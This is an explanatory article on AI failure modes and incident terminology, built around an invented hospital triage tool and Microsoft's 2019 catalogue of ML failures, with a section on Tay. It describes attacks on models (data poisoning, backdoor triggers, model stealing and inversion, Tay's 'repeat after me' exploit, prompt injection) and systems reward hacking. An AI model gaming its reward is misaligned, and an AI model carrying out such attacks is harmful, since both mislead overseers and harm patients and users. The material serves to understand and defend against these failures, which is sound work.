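# How deployed AI systems fail: failure modes, accidents, and the effects of single errors and large failures

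## Errors, accidents and large failures: the basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sort job applications, steer cars, answer customers and help hospitals decide whom to treat first. All of them make mistakes. Most of these mistakes do little harm, because someone notices in time or because little depended on the answer. A few kill a person, and a few do a smaller wrong to thousands of people before anyone sees the pattern. Researchers who study AI failures try to explain why some errors stay small and others become large failures. They borrow terms from aviation, nuclear power and computer security, which do not all use them in the same way.

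In an invented example, a hospital's emergency department buys a triage tool, a program that ranks arriving patients by how urgently they need a doctor. A nurse types in each patient's complaint, age, pulse, temperature and blood pressure. The tool returns a level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait for hours), which sets the patient's place in the queue.

### Models and systems

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A triage program written this way would contain a line such as "if systolic pressure is below 90, return level 1". If it ranked a patient wrongly, the cause would usually be a rule that someone wrote badly or forgot. An engineer could fix or add the rule and be fairly sure that the program would rank the same case correctly next time.

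Developers of a trained model collect past cases, say 500,000 emergency visits with the urgency that experienced staff assigned to each. They then run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the staff's ratings. The model learns some pattern for low blood pressure from these examples, without anyone writing a rule for it into the code, and the developers often cannot tell exactly which pattern it has learned.

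A model can be wrong even when every line of its code does what the programmer meant. The past cases used to train it may include few patients of a certain kind, or the staff who ranked those patients may have made a consistent mistake, which the model then reproduces. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the example of a data scientist who trains a model on flawed data: the AI may function as intended but make incorrect predictions. A model can also be wrong because of distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. For example, a tool trained on cases from mild winters in one city may be used during a heatwave in another.

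Trained models are also harder to repair. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why the usual cycle of finding a weakness and patching it works poorly for them. An effective patch may not exist, cost too much or introduce new problems, and a defence against one attack often fails against similar ones. Hoffmann is writing about attackers, but the argument rests on a model's behaviour being probabilistic and dependent on data, so it applies to ordinary mistakes as well. Retraining the triage model to rank one kind of patient correctly may change how it ranks other patients.

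The model is only one of the parts that can fail. A deployed system is an AI model in real use, together with the software, people and procedures around it. In the hospital, the system includes the form the nurse fills in, the screen, the nurse, and the rule about when she may overrule the tool. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the handbook of a public archive of AI harms, uses a similar definition that includes data, operators and workflows. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Its permissions, such as which files it can delete and which accounts it can change, are also part of the system.

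The wider boundary matters because two hospitals can run the same model and get different results. If nurses at one hospital re-examine everybody whom the tool ranks at 4 or 5, they will catch errors that go straight into the queue at the other. But human checks can also fail. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that ETS, a testing organisation, used to detect stand-ins in an English test taken by immigrants to the United Kingdom. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have raised doubts about the software. Two staff members had to agree before a result was invalidated, yet they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and marked the rest as questionable. The British government cancelled visas based on these results. Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers probably trusted the software's output too much.

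### Errors, hazards, incidents and accidents

An error is one wrong output or action, such as the tool giving level 4 to a patient who needed level 1. A failure mode is a recognisable way a system can go wrong, such as ranking heart attacks too low when the patient reports nausea instead of chest pain. Because a failure mode is a kind of error rather than a single event, people can list it in advance and look for it, sometimes with a red team, a group that attacks or stresses a system to find its failures. Microsoft's 2019 catalogue sorts failure modes into intentional ones, which an attacker causes, and unintentional ones, which arise without an attacker.

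Many errors hurt nobody. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has published commonly used definitions for the step from error to harm. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) call potential harm a hazard and actual harm an incident, and then grade the incidents.

| OECD term | Meaning, in short | In the hospital |
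|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident | The tool ranks some heart attacks too low, but nurses have caught every case so far |
| AI incident | It leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | A patient with appendicitis waits too long and needs a bigger operation |
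| Serious AI incident | The harm includes a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a comparably serious harm of the other types | A patient dies in the waiting room |
| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources | Every emergency department in a region misranks patients on the same day |

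The list of harms includes psychological harm, under health, and financial loss, under property. The words "directly or indirectly" cover cases where a person's action links the system to the harm. When a physician accepts a wrong treatment that a diagnostic tool suggested, for example, Perset and colleagues class the link as indirect, under overreliance. Whether an incident is "serious" depends heavily on context, and Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction define the term. Laws that require companies to report incidents set their own thresholds.

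An incident does not require an error, either. Hoffmann's category of "integration harm" covers systems that work as intended, with no attacker and no ill will, but still do harm because they do not suit the setting. For example, even if the triage tool ranks everyone correctly by urgency, an elderly man with a minor fracture may lie in a corridor all night because more urgent patients keep arriving.

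Deliberate misuse counts as an incident under the OECD definition, because Perset and Aranda extend "use" to include it. The AI Incident Database also includes misuse, so it can record a fraud that used a faked video even if the video generator worked as designed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) has a narrower scope and excludes security incidents, in which outsiders compromise the AI system itself. A count of "AI incidents" can therefore include both fraud and malfunctions, so a rise in the count does not necessarily mean that systems have become less reliable.

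"Accident" is a narrower term, meaning an unintended event in which a system causes harm. Older fields use the word differently. The OECD's 2023 paper *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* reports that the international scale for nuclear events classes events up to level 3 as incidents and those from level 4 upwards as accidents, so an accident there is a worse incident. The paper also warns that the word can mislead when someone meant to do the harm. An older classification in the AI Incident Database likewise uses "accident" as a value for intent. If intent is the test, a delivery robot that bruises a pedestrian's ankle has caused an accident, while a gang that uses a cloned voice to empty a company's bank account has not, however large the sum.

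Researchers disagree more about near misses than about misuse. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. The OECD's experts initially gave them a separate level, but dropped it because they found it hard to determine objectively when a hazard had come close to causing an incident. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. Atherton and McGregor do so only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. For example, the event qualifies if a doctor who happens to cross the waiting room notices that a patient ranked at level 5 has turned grey. It usually does not qualify if the tool's own alarm goes off, because the alarm is a built-in safeguard. The event is harder to classify if a nurse catches the error during a check required by hospital procedure, because the guide counts operators and workflows as parts of the system. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of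 an AI incident as of July 2025, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists the treatment of near misses as an unsettled question.

### Four routes to a large failure

A severe single error does great harm by itself. For example, a man of fifty comes in with sudden back pain. The nurse types "back pain", the triage tool returns level 5, the least urgent, and he dies of a torn aorta while waiting. The tool makes a similar error an hour later, when it ranks a patient with a kidney stone two levels too low. The first error was fatal mostly because of circumstances outside the model: the man had little time, nobody could undo the harm, and the ranking set his place in the queue without a second check.

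A repeated error is the same mistake in many separate cases. Suppose the training records held few heart attacks with nausea as the main complaint, so the tool tends to rank such patients too low. If 200 of the department's 40,000 patients a year have a heart attack of this kind and the tool underrates half of them, it makes 100 errors a year, or about two a week, spread over different shifts and nurses. Each looks like an ordinary misjudgement, and the pattern appears only when someone compares a year of cases. A nurse with the same tendency would affect only the patients on her own shifts, while the model affects patients on every shift until somebody changes it. Perset and Aranda allow for this kind of failure by including a "series of events" in their definition, because smaller incidents can add up to a serious one.

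In a cascade, one error causes further errors in connected parts. The hospital links the triage tool to a second tool, which uses the urgency levels of waiting patients to forecast how many staff the night will need. One evening the triage tool ranks a dozen very sick people too low. The staffing tool forecasts a quiet night, and the manager sends two nurses home. The remaining staff fall behind on repeat measurements, so the triage tool re-ranks patients using readings that are hours old and makes new errors. The staffing tool worked correctly on the numbers it received, so testing it alone would have found nothing wrong. Hoffmann, writing about security, advises preventing cascades by basing essential outputs on a combination of readings, never on a single input. Here, the forecast could also use the number of people in the waiting room.

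A common-cause failure is a set of simultaneous failures caused by one shared fault. For example, a vendor might send an update to all sixty hospitals that use its triage tool, and the new version might treat an empty blood-pressure field as a normal reading. At all sixty hospitals, the tool would then place some of the sickest patients near the back of the queue because nobody had time to enter their blood pressure.

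This case differs from a cascade because no hospital's error caused another's. Catching the first error in a cascade prevents the later ones, but catching the fault at one hospital after the update leaves it in place at the other fifty-nine. Backups help only if they do not share the fault, so a spare copy of the same model would not help. The hospitals may also be unable to send patients to a neighbouring hospital, as they usually would.

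A repeated error and a common-cause failure can both come from one defect in one model, and the difference between them is partly timing. If a hundred patients are misranked over a year, each shift can cope with its share, but staff may not cope if all hundred are misranked on one morning. The routes also combine. The faulty update would feed wrong levels to every staffing tool downstream, and any one of the misranked patients might die.

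### Severity and scale

A failure can be large in severity, meaning how bad it is for those it affects, or in scale, meaning how many people it affects. The failure that harmed the man with the torn aorta was of the highest severity but affected only him. If a different update slowed the tool so that 150 patients a day in each of sixty hospitals waited twenty minutes longer, 9,000 people would wait a total of 3,000 extra hours in one day, with hardly any harm to each of them. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A second check on low rankings might have saved the man, but it wouldn't prevent the longer waits. The vendor could have caught the slow update by trying it in one hospital first.

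Perset and Aranda treat severity and scale separately, listing level of severity, type of entity harmed and geographic scale as different dimensions of harm. Other schemes merge severity and scale. CSET's five levels of harm, which the OECD stocktaking reproduces, run from negligible to critical. "Severe" covers a small number of people killed or gravely injured, and "critical" covers many people killed. Each death is equally bad for the person who dies, so for deaths these two levels differ in scale, even though they are labelled as levels of severity. Whether an event is a disaster in the OECD's sense depends on the capacity to cope, and a disaster's effects can be local.

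Scale is also easy to misjudge from incident counts. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open question how to count harm when one model harms many people or causes harm in many separate deployments. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, which represented two conversations, and twelve for 2025, which represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations.

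## Microsoft's 2019 catalogue of failure modes

In November 2019, Microsoft and Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which lists 17 ways that machine-learning (ML) systems, which learn from past cases, can fail. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover of Microsoft wrote it with David O'Brien, Kendra Albert and Salomé Viljoen of Harvard. Other lists at the time covered attacks and accidents separately, but this one includes both, with eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones.

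The catalogue is based on the research literature. Researchers had written more than 200 papers on attacks alone in the previous two years, more than practitioners could keep up with. The authors drafted a first version in 2018, tested it with security and ML teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, a standards organisation and governments, and then revised it. In these trials, software developers and lawyers often mistook an ML failure for a familiar problem, such as the theft of data from a server, so the authors tried to show how ML failures differ from ordinary software failures. The catalogue is also meant for policymakers and for incident responders, the staff who deal with an attack once somebody reports it.

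### Eleven attacks

For each attack, the catalogue lists the security property it compromises. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access the data, algorithm or model. Integrity means that only authorised people can modify the system, and availability means that authorised people can reach it. The catalogue also states what the attacker must know. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the algorithm or has the model's source code.

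| Attack | Property | What the attacker knows or controls | Breach of access in the traditional sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Integrity | Black box for X-rays, white box for speech | No |
| Poisoning | Integrity | Black box | No |
| Model inversion | Confidentiality | Black box or white box | No |
| Membership inference | Confidentiality | Black box | No |
| Model stealing | Confidentiality | Queries and answers | No |
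| Reprogramming | Integrity, availability | A specially crafted query | No |
| Adversarial example in the physical world | Integrity | An object in front of the camera | No |
| Malicious provider recovers training data | Confidentiality | The model it supplied | Yes |
| Attack on the supply chain | Integrity | A shared model that others download | Yes |
| Backdoor | Confidentiality, integrity | The training process | Yes |
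| Exploit of software dependencies | All three | A bug in ordinary code | Yes |

The authors mark only the first four attacks as black box or white box. The later entries in that column follow from their descriptions.

In a perturbation attack, the attacker makes a small, hidden change to the input. Researchers added noise to an X-ray image, which changed the model's reading from normal to abnormal. Others altered a few characters in a text so that the translation dropped a word, or changed a speech recording so that software transcribed it as something else entirely. The attack also works with physical objects, such as patterned sunglasses that researchers made to keep a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. Reprogramming goes further by making the model perform a different task. Researchers got an image classifier to count squares by crafting its input. They suggested that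 a spammer could similarly use a photo service's classifier to solve the picture puzzles that keep automated programs from opening accounts.

A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds false records to the training data, either to change the answer in particular cases or to ruin the model altogether. The catalogue's main example is a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Adding malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the recommended dose by 75.06% for half of the patients. The figure comes from *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), in which Matthew Jagielski and colleagues attacked several linear models they had trained on public data, and no patient took the doses these models recommended. The median dose in the warfarin data was 30 milligrams a week, so a change of 75.06% could raise it to more than 52. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the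 change for half of the patients reached 139.31% on one type of model.

The catalogue's "black box" label for the warfarin attack is only partly right. Jagielski and colleagues got the dosage figures with an attack that needs a good deal of information about the model. In a separate test, they built the attack using a substitute set of records, and it did at least as well on the warfarin data. They also designed a defence that, in most of their experiments, kept the model's error within about 1% of what it would have been without poisoning. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) returned to the warfarin case and reported that poisoning 2% of the samples cut the number of patients with an acceptable dose by up to 22%, and that a defence recovered much of the loss. Poisoning shows how one act can become a repeated error, because the attacker tampers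 with the data once and the model then misjudges many patients.

Three attacks extract information through ordinary queries. In model inversion, the attacker recovers private data from the model's answers. Given only a name and access to a face-recognition model, researchers reconstructed a face well enough for paid online workers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. In model stealing, the attacker uses the answers to build a copy of the model. Researchers copied a credit-risk model on BigML, a commercial service, with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, which can be sensitive if, for example, everyone in the data had the same disease. In the catalogue's example, researchers predicted a patient's main medical procedure from age, gender and hospital. This fits the definition badly, since predicting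 a procedure doesn't reveal whether the patient's record was in the data.

The last four attackers either take part in building the system or exploit its ordinary code. A malicious provider can supply a model that lets it recover the customer's training data, and researchers reconstructed faces and texts this way. A provider can also train a backdoor into the model, so that it works well until a secret trigger appears. One street-sign classifier read stop signs as speed limits only when they carried a special sticker. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a model that many developers download and adapt. In one public collection of models, researchers found 22 with no digital fingerprint to check and one whose fingerprint did not match the published one, which suggests tampering. Finally, an attacker can exploit a bug in the software around the model. Researchers made an image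 classifier fail by giving it a corrupt input that triggered such a bug.

### What happened to Tay

Tay is the catalogue's second example of poisoning and its only case of a system that went wrong in public use. Microsoft released the chatbot, with the persona of a 19-year-old American girl, on Twitter and two messaging services in March 2016. Within hours it was posting that Hitler was right. It sent more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

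According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, Tay failed because it was trained on a fraction of its past conversations, which let abusive users taint its later conversations with everyone else. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a case study by the security organisation MITRE, gives the same explanation and adds that the users did this with a "repeat after me" command that made Tay echo any text.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) disputes this. The blogger read the posts on 4chan, a message board whose users had been baiting Tay since 11 that morning, and concluded that hours of abuse had not changed the bot much. At 16:50 a user stumbled on the phrase "repeat after me", and five minutes later another posted instructions. The blogger first assumed that Tay learned from the text it repeated, but withdrew the claim the same day after finding no later use of that text. On this account, most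 of the worst tweets were text that users had told Tay to repeat, and the fault was a leftover feature that testers should have removed. The blogger had no access to Tay's code, relied partly on screenshots that the trolls had chosen, and found at least one offensive reply that nobody had dictated.

The two explanations differ on how the damage could spread. If Tay learned from abuse, a few hundred hostile users could change what it said to thousands of friendly ones. If it only echoed users, someone had to type each vile tweet first, and the damage grew only because people shared the tweets. The public evidence does not show how much learning and echoing each contributed, but it suggests that Tay, the catalogue's best real-world example of poisoning, may have been largely a failure of ordinary software testing.

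### Attacks without a break-in

In the first seven attacks, the attacker sends the system the sort of input it accepts from anyone, or adds data to a source from which it already learns, without stealing a password or getting past a barrier. Access controls therefore give less protection than they do against ordinary intruders, and the law may also give less. The main American statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A separate provision covers people who knowingly transmit code or commands and intentionally cause damage.

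*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018), which shares four authors with the catalogue, had already applied these rules to ML attacks. It suggests that the warfarin attack could plausibly break the law, because a prosecutor could describe the false records as code that damaged the model. It treats Tay as a harder case, because when a system is supposed to learn from whatever people tell it, a court would have to decide when harmless input becomes malicious and when the system counts as damaged. The paper also suggests a prosecutor could argue that altering the image of a cheque so that a bank's software reads a higher sum is a crime under the Act.

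By 2020 two of the same authors were more doubtful that altering inputs creates legal liability. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) imagined a legitimate customer of an image-recognition service who only sends queries and reads the answers. They thought a customer who tricked the model into a wrong answer was unlikely to be liable, because the trick doesn't bypass a technical barrier or destroy or impair data. Liability for copying the model is less clear, because terms of use often forbid reverse engineering and federal appeals courts had split four to three over whether someone who breaks a policy or a service's terms of use exceeds authorised access.

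The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted. How the statute applies to attacks on AI remains unsettled, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). It has no exemption for research. However, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) cites a May 2022 policy in which the Justice Department told its lawyers to decline cases against good-faith security research. Copyright may not help companies much either when their models are copied. Siva Kumar and colleagues argued in their 2018 paper that copyright protects code as written and not what the code does, so a rebuilt model would probably not infringe.

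The "no breach" label can be challenged even for the catalogue's first example. Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, diagrammed an X-ray system in his blog post *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). He noted that anybody can add noise to a copy of an image, but that putting the altered image back into the hospital's records takes special privileges, and that tampering is a very traditional kind of misuse. Whether an attack involves a breach depends on what access the attacker already has to the deployed system, but the catalogue describes attacks on models without showing the systems around them.

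### Six failures without an attacker

The first two unintentional failures, reward hacking and side effects, go back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed five research problems about accidents. They defined an accident as a harmful and unexpected result from a system that designers built and deployed for a particular task. Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that learns by reinforcement, trying out actions and getting a numerical reward for good results.

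Reward hacking occurs when a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans could make new messes. Amodei and colleagues trace such failures to general causes rather than to careless designers. For instance, sensors show only part of the world, so designers reward the robot for what it sees instead of what is actually there. A measure that normally tracks success can also stop doing so once the system is rewarded for it. A robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, but one rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

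The catalogue also describes a feedback loop in which each round makes a small initial error larger. If an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type, an ad that gets a brief burst of clicks becomes more visible, gets more clicks, and can end up permanently dominant.

Side effects are damage that a system does while pursuing its goal because its reward doesn't account for that damage. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. Designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list every object that might break. Penalizing any change to the room would make the robot resist changes that people make. Designers could instead penalize differences from how the room would look if the robot did nothing. Even that needs care, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

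Distributional shift is also among the five problems. The 2016 paper's example is a robot whose habits, learned in an office, may be dangerous on a factory floor. The catalogue's example is a simulated agent that learned to avoid lava but failed after researchers moved the lava slightly. Siva Kumar and colleagues left out the other two problems. Safe exploration is about systems that do harm while trying things out, such as a robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical socket. Scalable oversight is about goals that are impractical to check often, so the system learns from substitutes that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks happy.

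The remaining three entries concern inputs and testing. A natural adversarial example is an input that fools the model even though no attacker has altered it. Researchers find such inputs by hard negative mining, a search for cases that the model gets wrong. Common corruption covers everyday disturbances such as fog, noise, tilt or a change in brightness, which significantly lower the accuracy of image classifiers. Incomplete testing means that developers never tried the system in the conditions it would meet. The catalogue's example is a stop sign knocked down by the wind, which a self-driving car is more likely to encounter than a sign altered by an attacker.

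### The threat model and the bug bar

The catalogue leaves remedies to a companion document, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). A threat model is a structured review, ideally before release, of what could go wrong with a product. This one assumes that someone has already compromised the training data, and the document describes such tampering as the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. Reviewers are given questions to ask, including whether the product learns from what users type, whether the team could trace a bad record back to the moment it entered the data, and how anyone would notice wrong outputs that trigger no error report.

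Marshall and colleagues describe each of the eleven attacks, with defences, parallels from ordinary security and severity ratings. They compare the supply-chain attack to an app store that unknowingly hosts malware and rate it critical. They also rate targeted poisoning critical, but put indiscriminate poisoning one step lower, at "important". They rate model stealing important for security-sensitive models and moderate otherwise. Membership inference has no security rating because Microsoft handles it as a privacy issue.

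These ratings feed into a "bug bar", the scale a company's security staff use to decide how urgent a reported flaw is. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the catalogue helped Microsoft change its development process across the whole organisation and gave its data scientists and security engineers a common language. This is their own account, and they give no figures for flaws found or prevented. The bug bar leaves out six of the catalogue's 17 entries because it covers only malicious behaviour, as Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) state in their bug-bar supplement. For example, an engineer who finds that a classifier fails in fog can name the failure from the catalogue but gets no rating for it.

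Later versions give more weight to who is harmed. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) gives a higher rating when a manipulated answer reaches other users or affects decisions about them. Microsoft's severity table rates poisoning critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users, and low if only the attacker sees the results. The ratings thus roughly account for the number of people affected. But the company still excludes ordinary mistakes, since a wrong answer counts as a vulnerability only if someone can produce it consistently by altering a valid input, with a demonstrable effect on security.

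Counterfit, Microsoft's software for attacking its own models, did include tests for one of the unintentional failures, common corruption, alongside simulated attacks by the time *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) was published. Other organisations adopted the catalogue's terms. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) divides failures into intentional and unintentional ones and cites the catalogue for its eleven attacks. *Failure mode in machine learning* turns the catalogue's 17 entries into a set of labels for MISP, a platform where security teams share threat reports.

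### Classifying one failure

Suppose that the vendor of the hospital triage tool from the previous section retrains it every month on ratings that hospitals send back. In June, 300 of the 12,000 new records show patients with chest pain at level 4, which means they can wait. In July the tool begins to rank chest pain too low. An engineer with the catalogue and the threat model would proceed roughly like this:

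1. **Look for an attacker.** The vendor traces the 300 records to one hospital, where an employee with a grudge entered them on purpose. The failure is intentional.
2. **Find the stage.** The false records entered during training, so this is poisoning and not perturbation. They all concern one complaint, which makes it targeted.
3. **Name the property.** The employee changed how the model behaves without any right to do so. He damaged its integrity.
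4. **Work out what he knew.** He had never seen the code or the rest of the data, so the attack was black box.
5. **Check for a breach of access.** Sending in ratings was part of his job and he used his own account. There was no breach in the traditional sense, though there would have been one if he had used a colleague's password.
6. **Rate it.** Targeted poisoning is critical. The vendor should go back to an earlier version of the model, remove the records and retrain, and from then on watch the incoming data for sudden changes.

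Now suppose the employee is innocent and a faulty export program at the hospital changed 300 correct ratings of 2 to 4. The records, the model and the patients who wait too long are the same. The first step now leads to the unintentional half of the catalogue, where no category fits well, and the bug bar gives no rating. The tool isn't gaming a reward, and the patients in July are no different from those in May. "Incomplete testing" comes closest, because a trial on known chest-pain cases would have exposed the fault, but it explains only why nobody caught the error.

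The catalogue also classifies the event the same way whether the vendor catches it at one hospital after a day or at sixty hospitals after a year, although that difference matters more to the patients than whether anyone meant harm.

### What critics found, and what the list leaves out

Part of the trouble is the paper's definition of an unintentional failure. In the abstract, it is one where the system produces an "inherently unsafe" outcome. In the body, the outcome is "formally correct but completely unsafe". The second phrase fits reward hacking and side effects, where the system does exactly what it is rewarded for. It doesn't fit a classifier that misidentifies an object in fog, because that answer is wrong. Distributional shift and natural adversarial examples usually produce wrong answers too. The abstract's wording is broad enough to cover these errors, but few mistakes are unsafe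 in themselves. The danger of a wrong triage level, for example, depends on whether a nurse checks it.

A month after publication, Ganesh Pai raised a different problem in *Failure Modes in ML* (Pai, 2019), a message to a mailing list for system-safety specialists. He wrote that some of the entries are failure modes of ML components, while others belong to the development process and would be potential causes of the first kind. He asked whether it was common to combine the two. Incomplete testing is the clearest example of the second kind, since it describes something developers failed to do. A car that misses a fallen stop sign could appear under incomplete testing or distributional shift, and someone who counted failures by entry might count it twice. Amodei and colleagues deliberately sorted their problems by where in the design process things go wrong. That is a sensible way to organise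 research, but investigators need to know both what the system did and why.

The 2019 catalogue also has little on people. It has no entry for an operator who trusts the system too much, or for a company that stops enforcing its own safety rules. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems from 2016 with real cases, among them an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. The gap in supervising the driver was mostly organisational, not technical, because Uber's managers could check on their test drivers but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe also discuss a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, in which a Texas hospital invested $62 million over five years. The system learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law kept patient records out of reach, and when the project ended, doctors still did not trust it enough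 to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction alone.

Shostack was also surprised to find so little about bias in the catalogue or the threat model, such as face recognition that works less well for some races. He argued that distributional shift does not quite cover bias, because a model can learn it from data that represents the world accurately. He also saw Tay's influence in the threat model's questions about harm to customers, since three of the eight concerned trolling or bad publicity.

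Apart from Tay, the catalogue's examples are laboratory demonstrations, tests by researchers on commercial services, and thought experiments. None of the six unintentional entries describes harm by a system in use, and the vase example is hypothetical. Such demonstrations show that a failure is possible, but an attacker outside the laboratory has more to overcome. CSET's *Securing AI* argues that ML exploits tend to ignore practical obstacles such as gaining access, changing light, and backup sensors.

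Some later evidence concerns deployed systems. In their 2020 legal paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who steered a Tesla off course with stickers on the road, and others who got ransomware past Cylance, a commercial antivirus program, by appending harmless code from a game. In *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Microsoft and MITRE announced a matrix of attacks for security analysts. Microsoft included only methods that the two had found effective against ML systems in actual use. This evidence makes the attacks more credible as threats, but it doesn't show how often criminals use them.

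Siva Kumar and colleagues do not estimate how often any of the 17 failures happens or trace its consequences. They hint at how many people a failure might reach in only one entry, where they describe an attacker who tampers with a shared model as "poisoning the well for anyone else". Every developer who downloads that model gets the same fault, so the tampering could lead to a common-cause failure. For the other entries, readers have to work out the consequences themselves, such as that a perturbed X-ray may harm one patient while a poisoned dosing model may harm every patient whose dose it sets.

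### A living document

The catalogue describes itself as "a living document" that will change as threats do. It leaves out defences, for the stated reason that they depend on the particular system. Shostack wanted names and version numbers so that people could tell which edition they were discussing.

The version now on Microsoft's website is still dated November 2019 and has no version number. It has the same 17 entries, numbered from 1 to 17, whereas the paper's numbering restarts at 1 for the unintentional failures. The larger change is that the website omits the paper's commentary on whether each attacker misuses the system in a technological sense. It keeps only a yes or no in its summary table, although its introduction still says the commentary is included. In places, the paper also adds questions for lawyers. Under the supply-chain attack, these include whether a model collection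 fails in its duty of care if it does not check for tampering, and whether a developer who unknowingly used a tampered model is liable to customers. Without the commentary, some answers look firmer than they are. For the malicious provider, the website has "yes" under breach of access, while the paper says that it may depend on the contract.

The website also omits failures that became common with chatbots and agents. It has no entry for language models that invent facts, or for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text or web page take over the model. The closest entry to prompt injection is reprogramming. Microsoft covered prompt injection in the 2023 severity classification and later published separate catalogues for agents. It is also extending its secure development process to AI. In *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026), Microsoft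 argues that traditional threat modelling assumed predictable software and that generative and agentic systems break many of those assumptions. Yet its newer guidance still refers developers to the 2019 threat model if their generative-AI applications handle sensitive data.

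## Other catalogues, and how failure modes are ranked

Microsoft's 2019 catalogue of failure modes mostly contains failures produced in a laboratory, because Siva Kumar and colleagues worked from research papers. Other lists contain different failures because they draw on different sources. Some rely on their makers' judgement, some classify press reports, and the newest use logs from running systems.

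### Lists built on judgement

In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Neumann listed ten sources of computer risk. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, reprint the list, which ranges from mistakes in the requirements, design flaws and program bugs to operators' slips, wilful misuse and acts of God. They found it too broad because it includes hardware, and too narrow because it has little detail on software. But it includes inadvertent mistakes by users and faulty upgrades, which the 2019 catalogue omits. A faulty upgrade caused the invented triage tool to fail at sixty hospitals on the same day.

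Scott and Yampolskiy replaced the list with four questions about each failure: what harm it did and to whom (individuals, a company or a community), how far anyone intended it, how hard it was to prevent, and at what stage of the product's life, from first concept to decommissioning, it arose. They divide Microsoft's "unintentional" failures into accidental ones, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and negligent ones, which somebody could have.

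Scott and Yampolskiy then coded dozens of reported cases. They classified the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as accidental, preventable with some difficulty, and a fault of concept or design. The 2019 catalogue treats Tay as a case of poisoning, which makes the failure intentional. Both labels are defensible, since the first fits Microsoft's conduct and the second fits that of the users who baited the bot. Scott and Yampolskiy concede that codes for intention and preventability are partly subjective.

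Their scheme records the size of a failure poorly. The code marks the type of victim and not the number, so "individuals" can mean one person or everybody alive. They consider scale only for future scenarios, such as autonomous weapons and self-replicating machines, in a chart they describe as qualitative.

### Lists built on reported cases

For *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues started with a spreadsheet of more than 800 AI controversies that journalism professionals had helped compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, tagged each with a cause, and merged the tags into categories over several rounds. They argued that policy debates, including those among critics of AI, assume that the products work, and that weighing a product's benefits against its drawbacks makes little sense if it has no benefits.

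"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" sorts failures into four main categories. Two of these, engineering failures and failures after deployment, overlap with the 2019 catalogue. The paper adds impossible tasks and communication failures.

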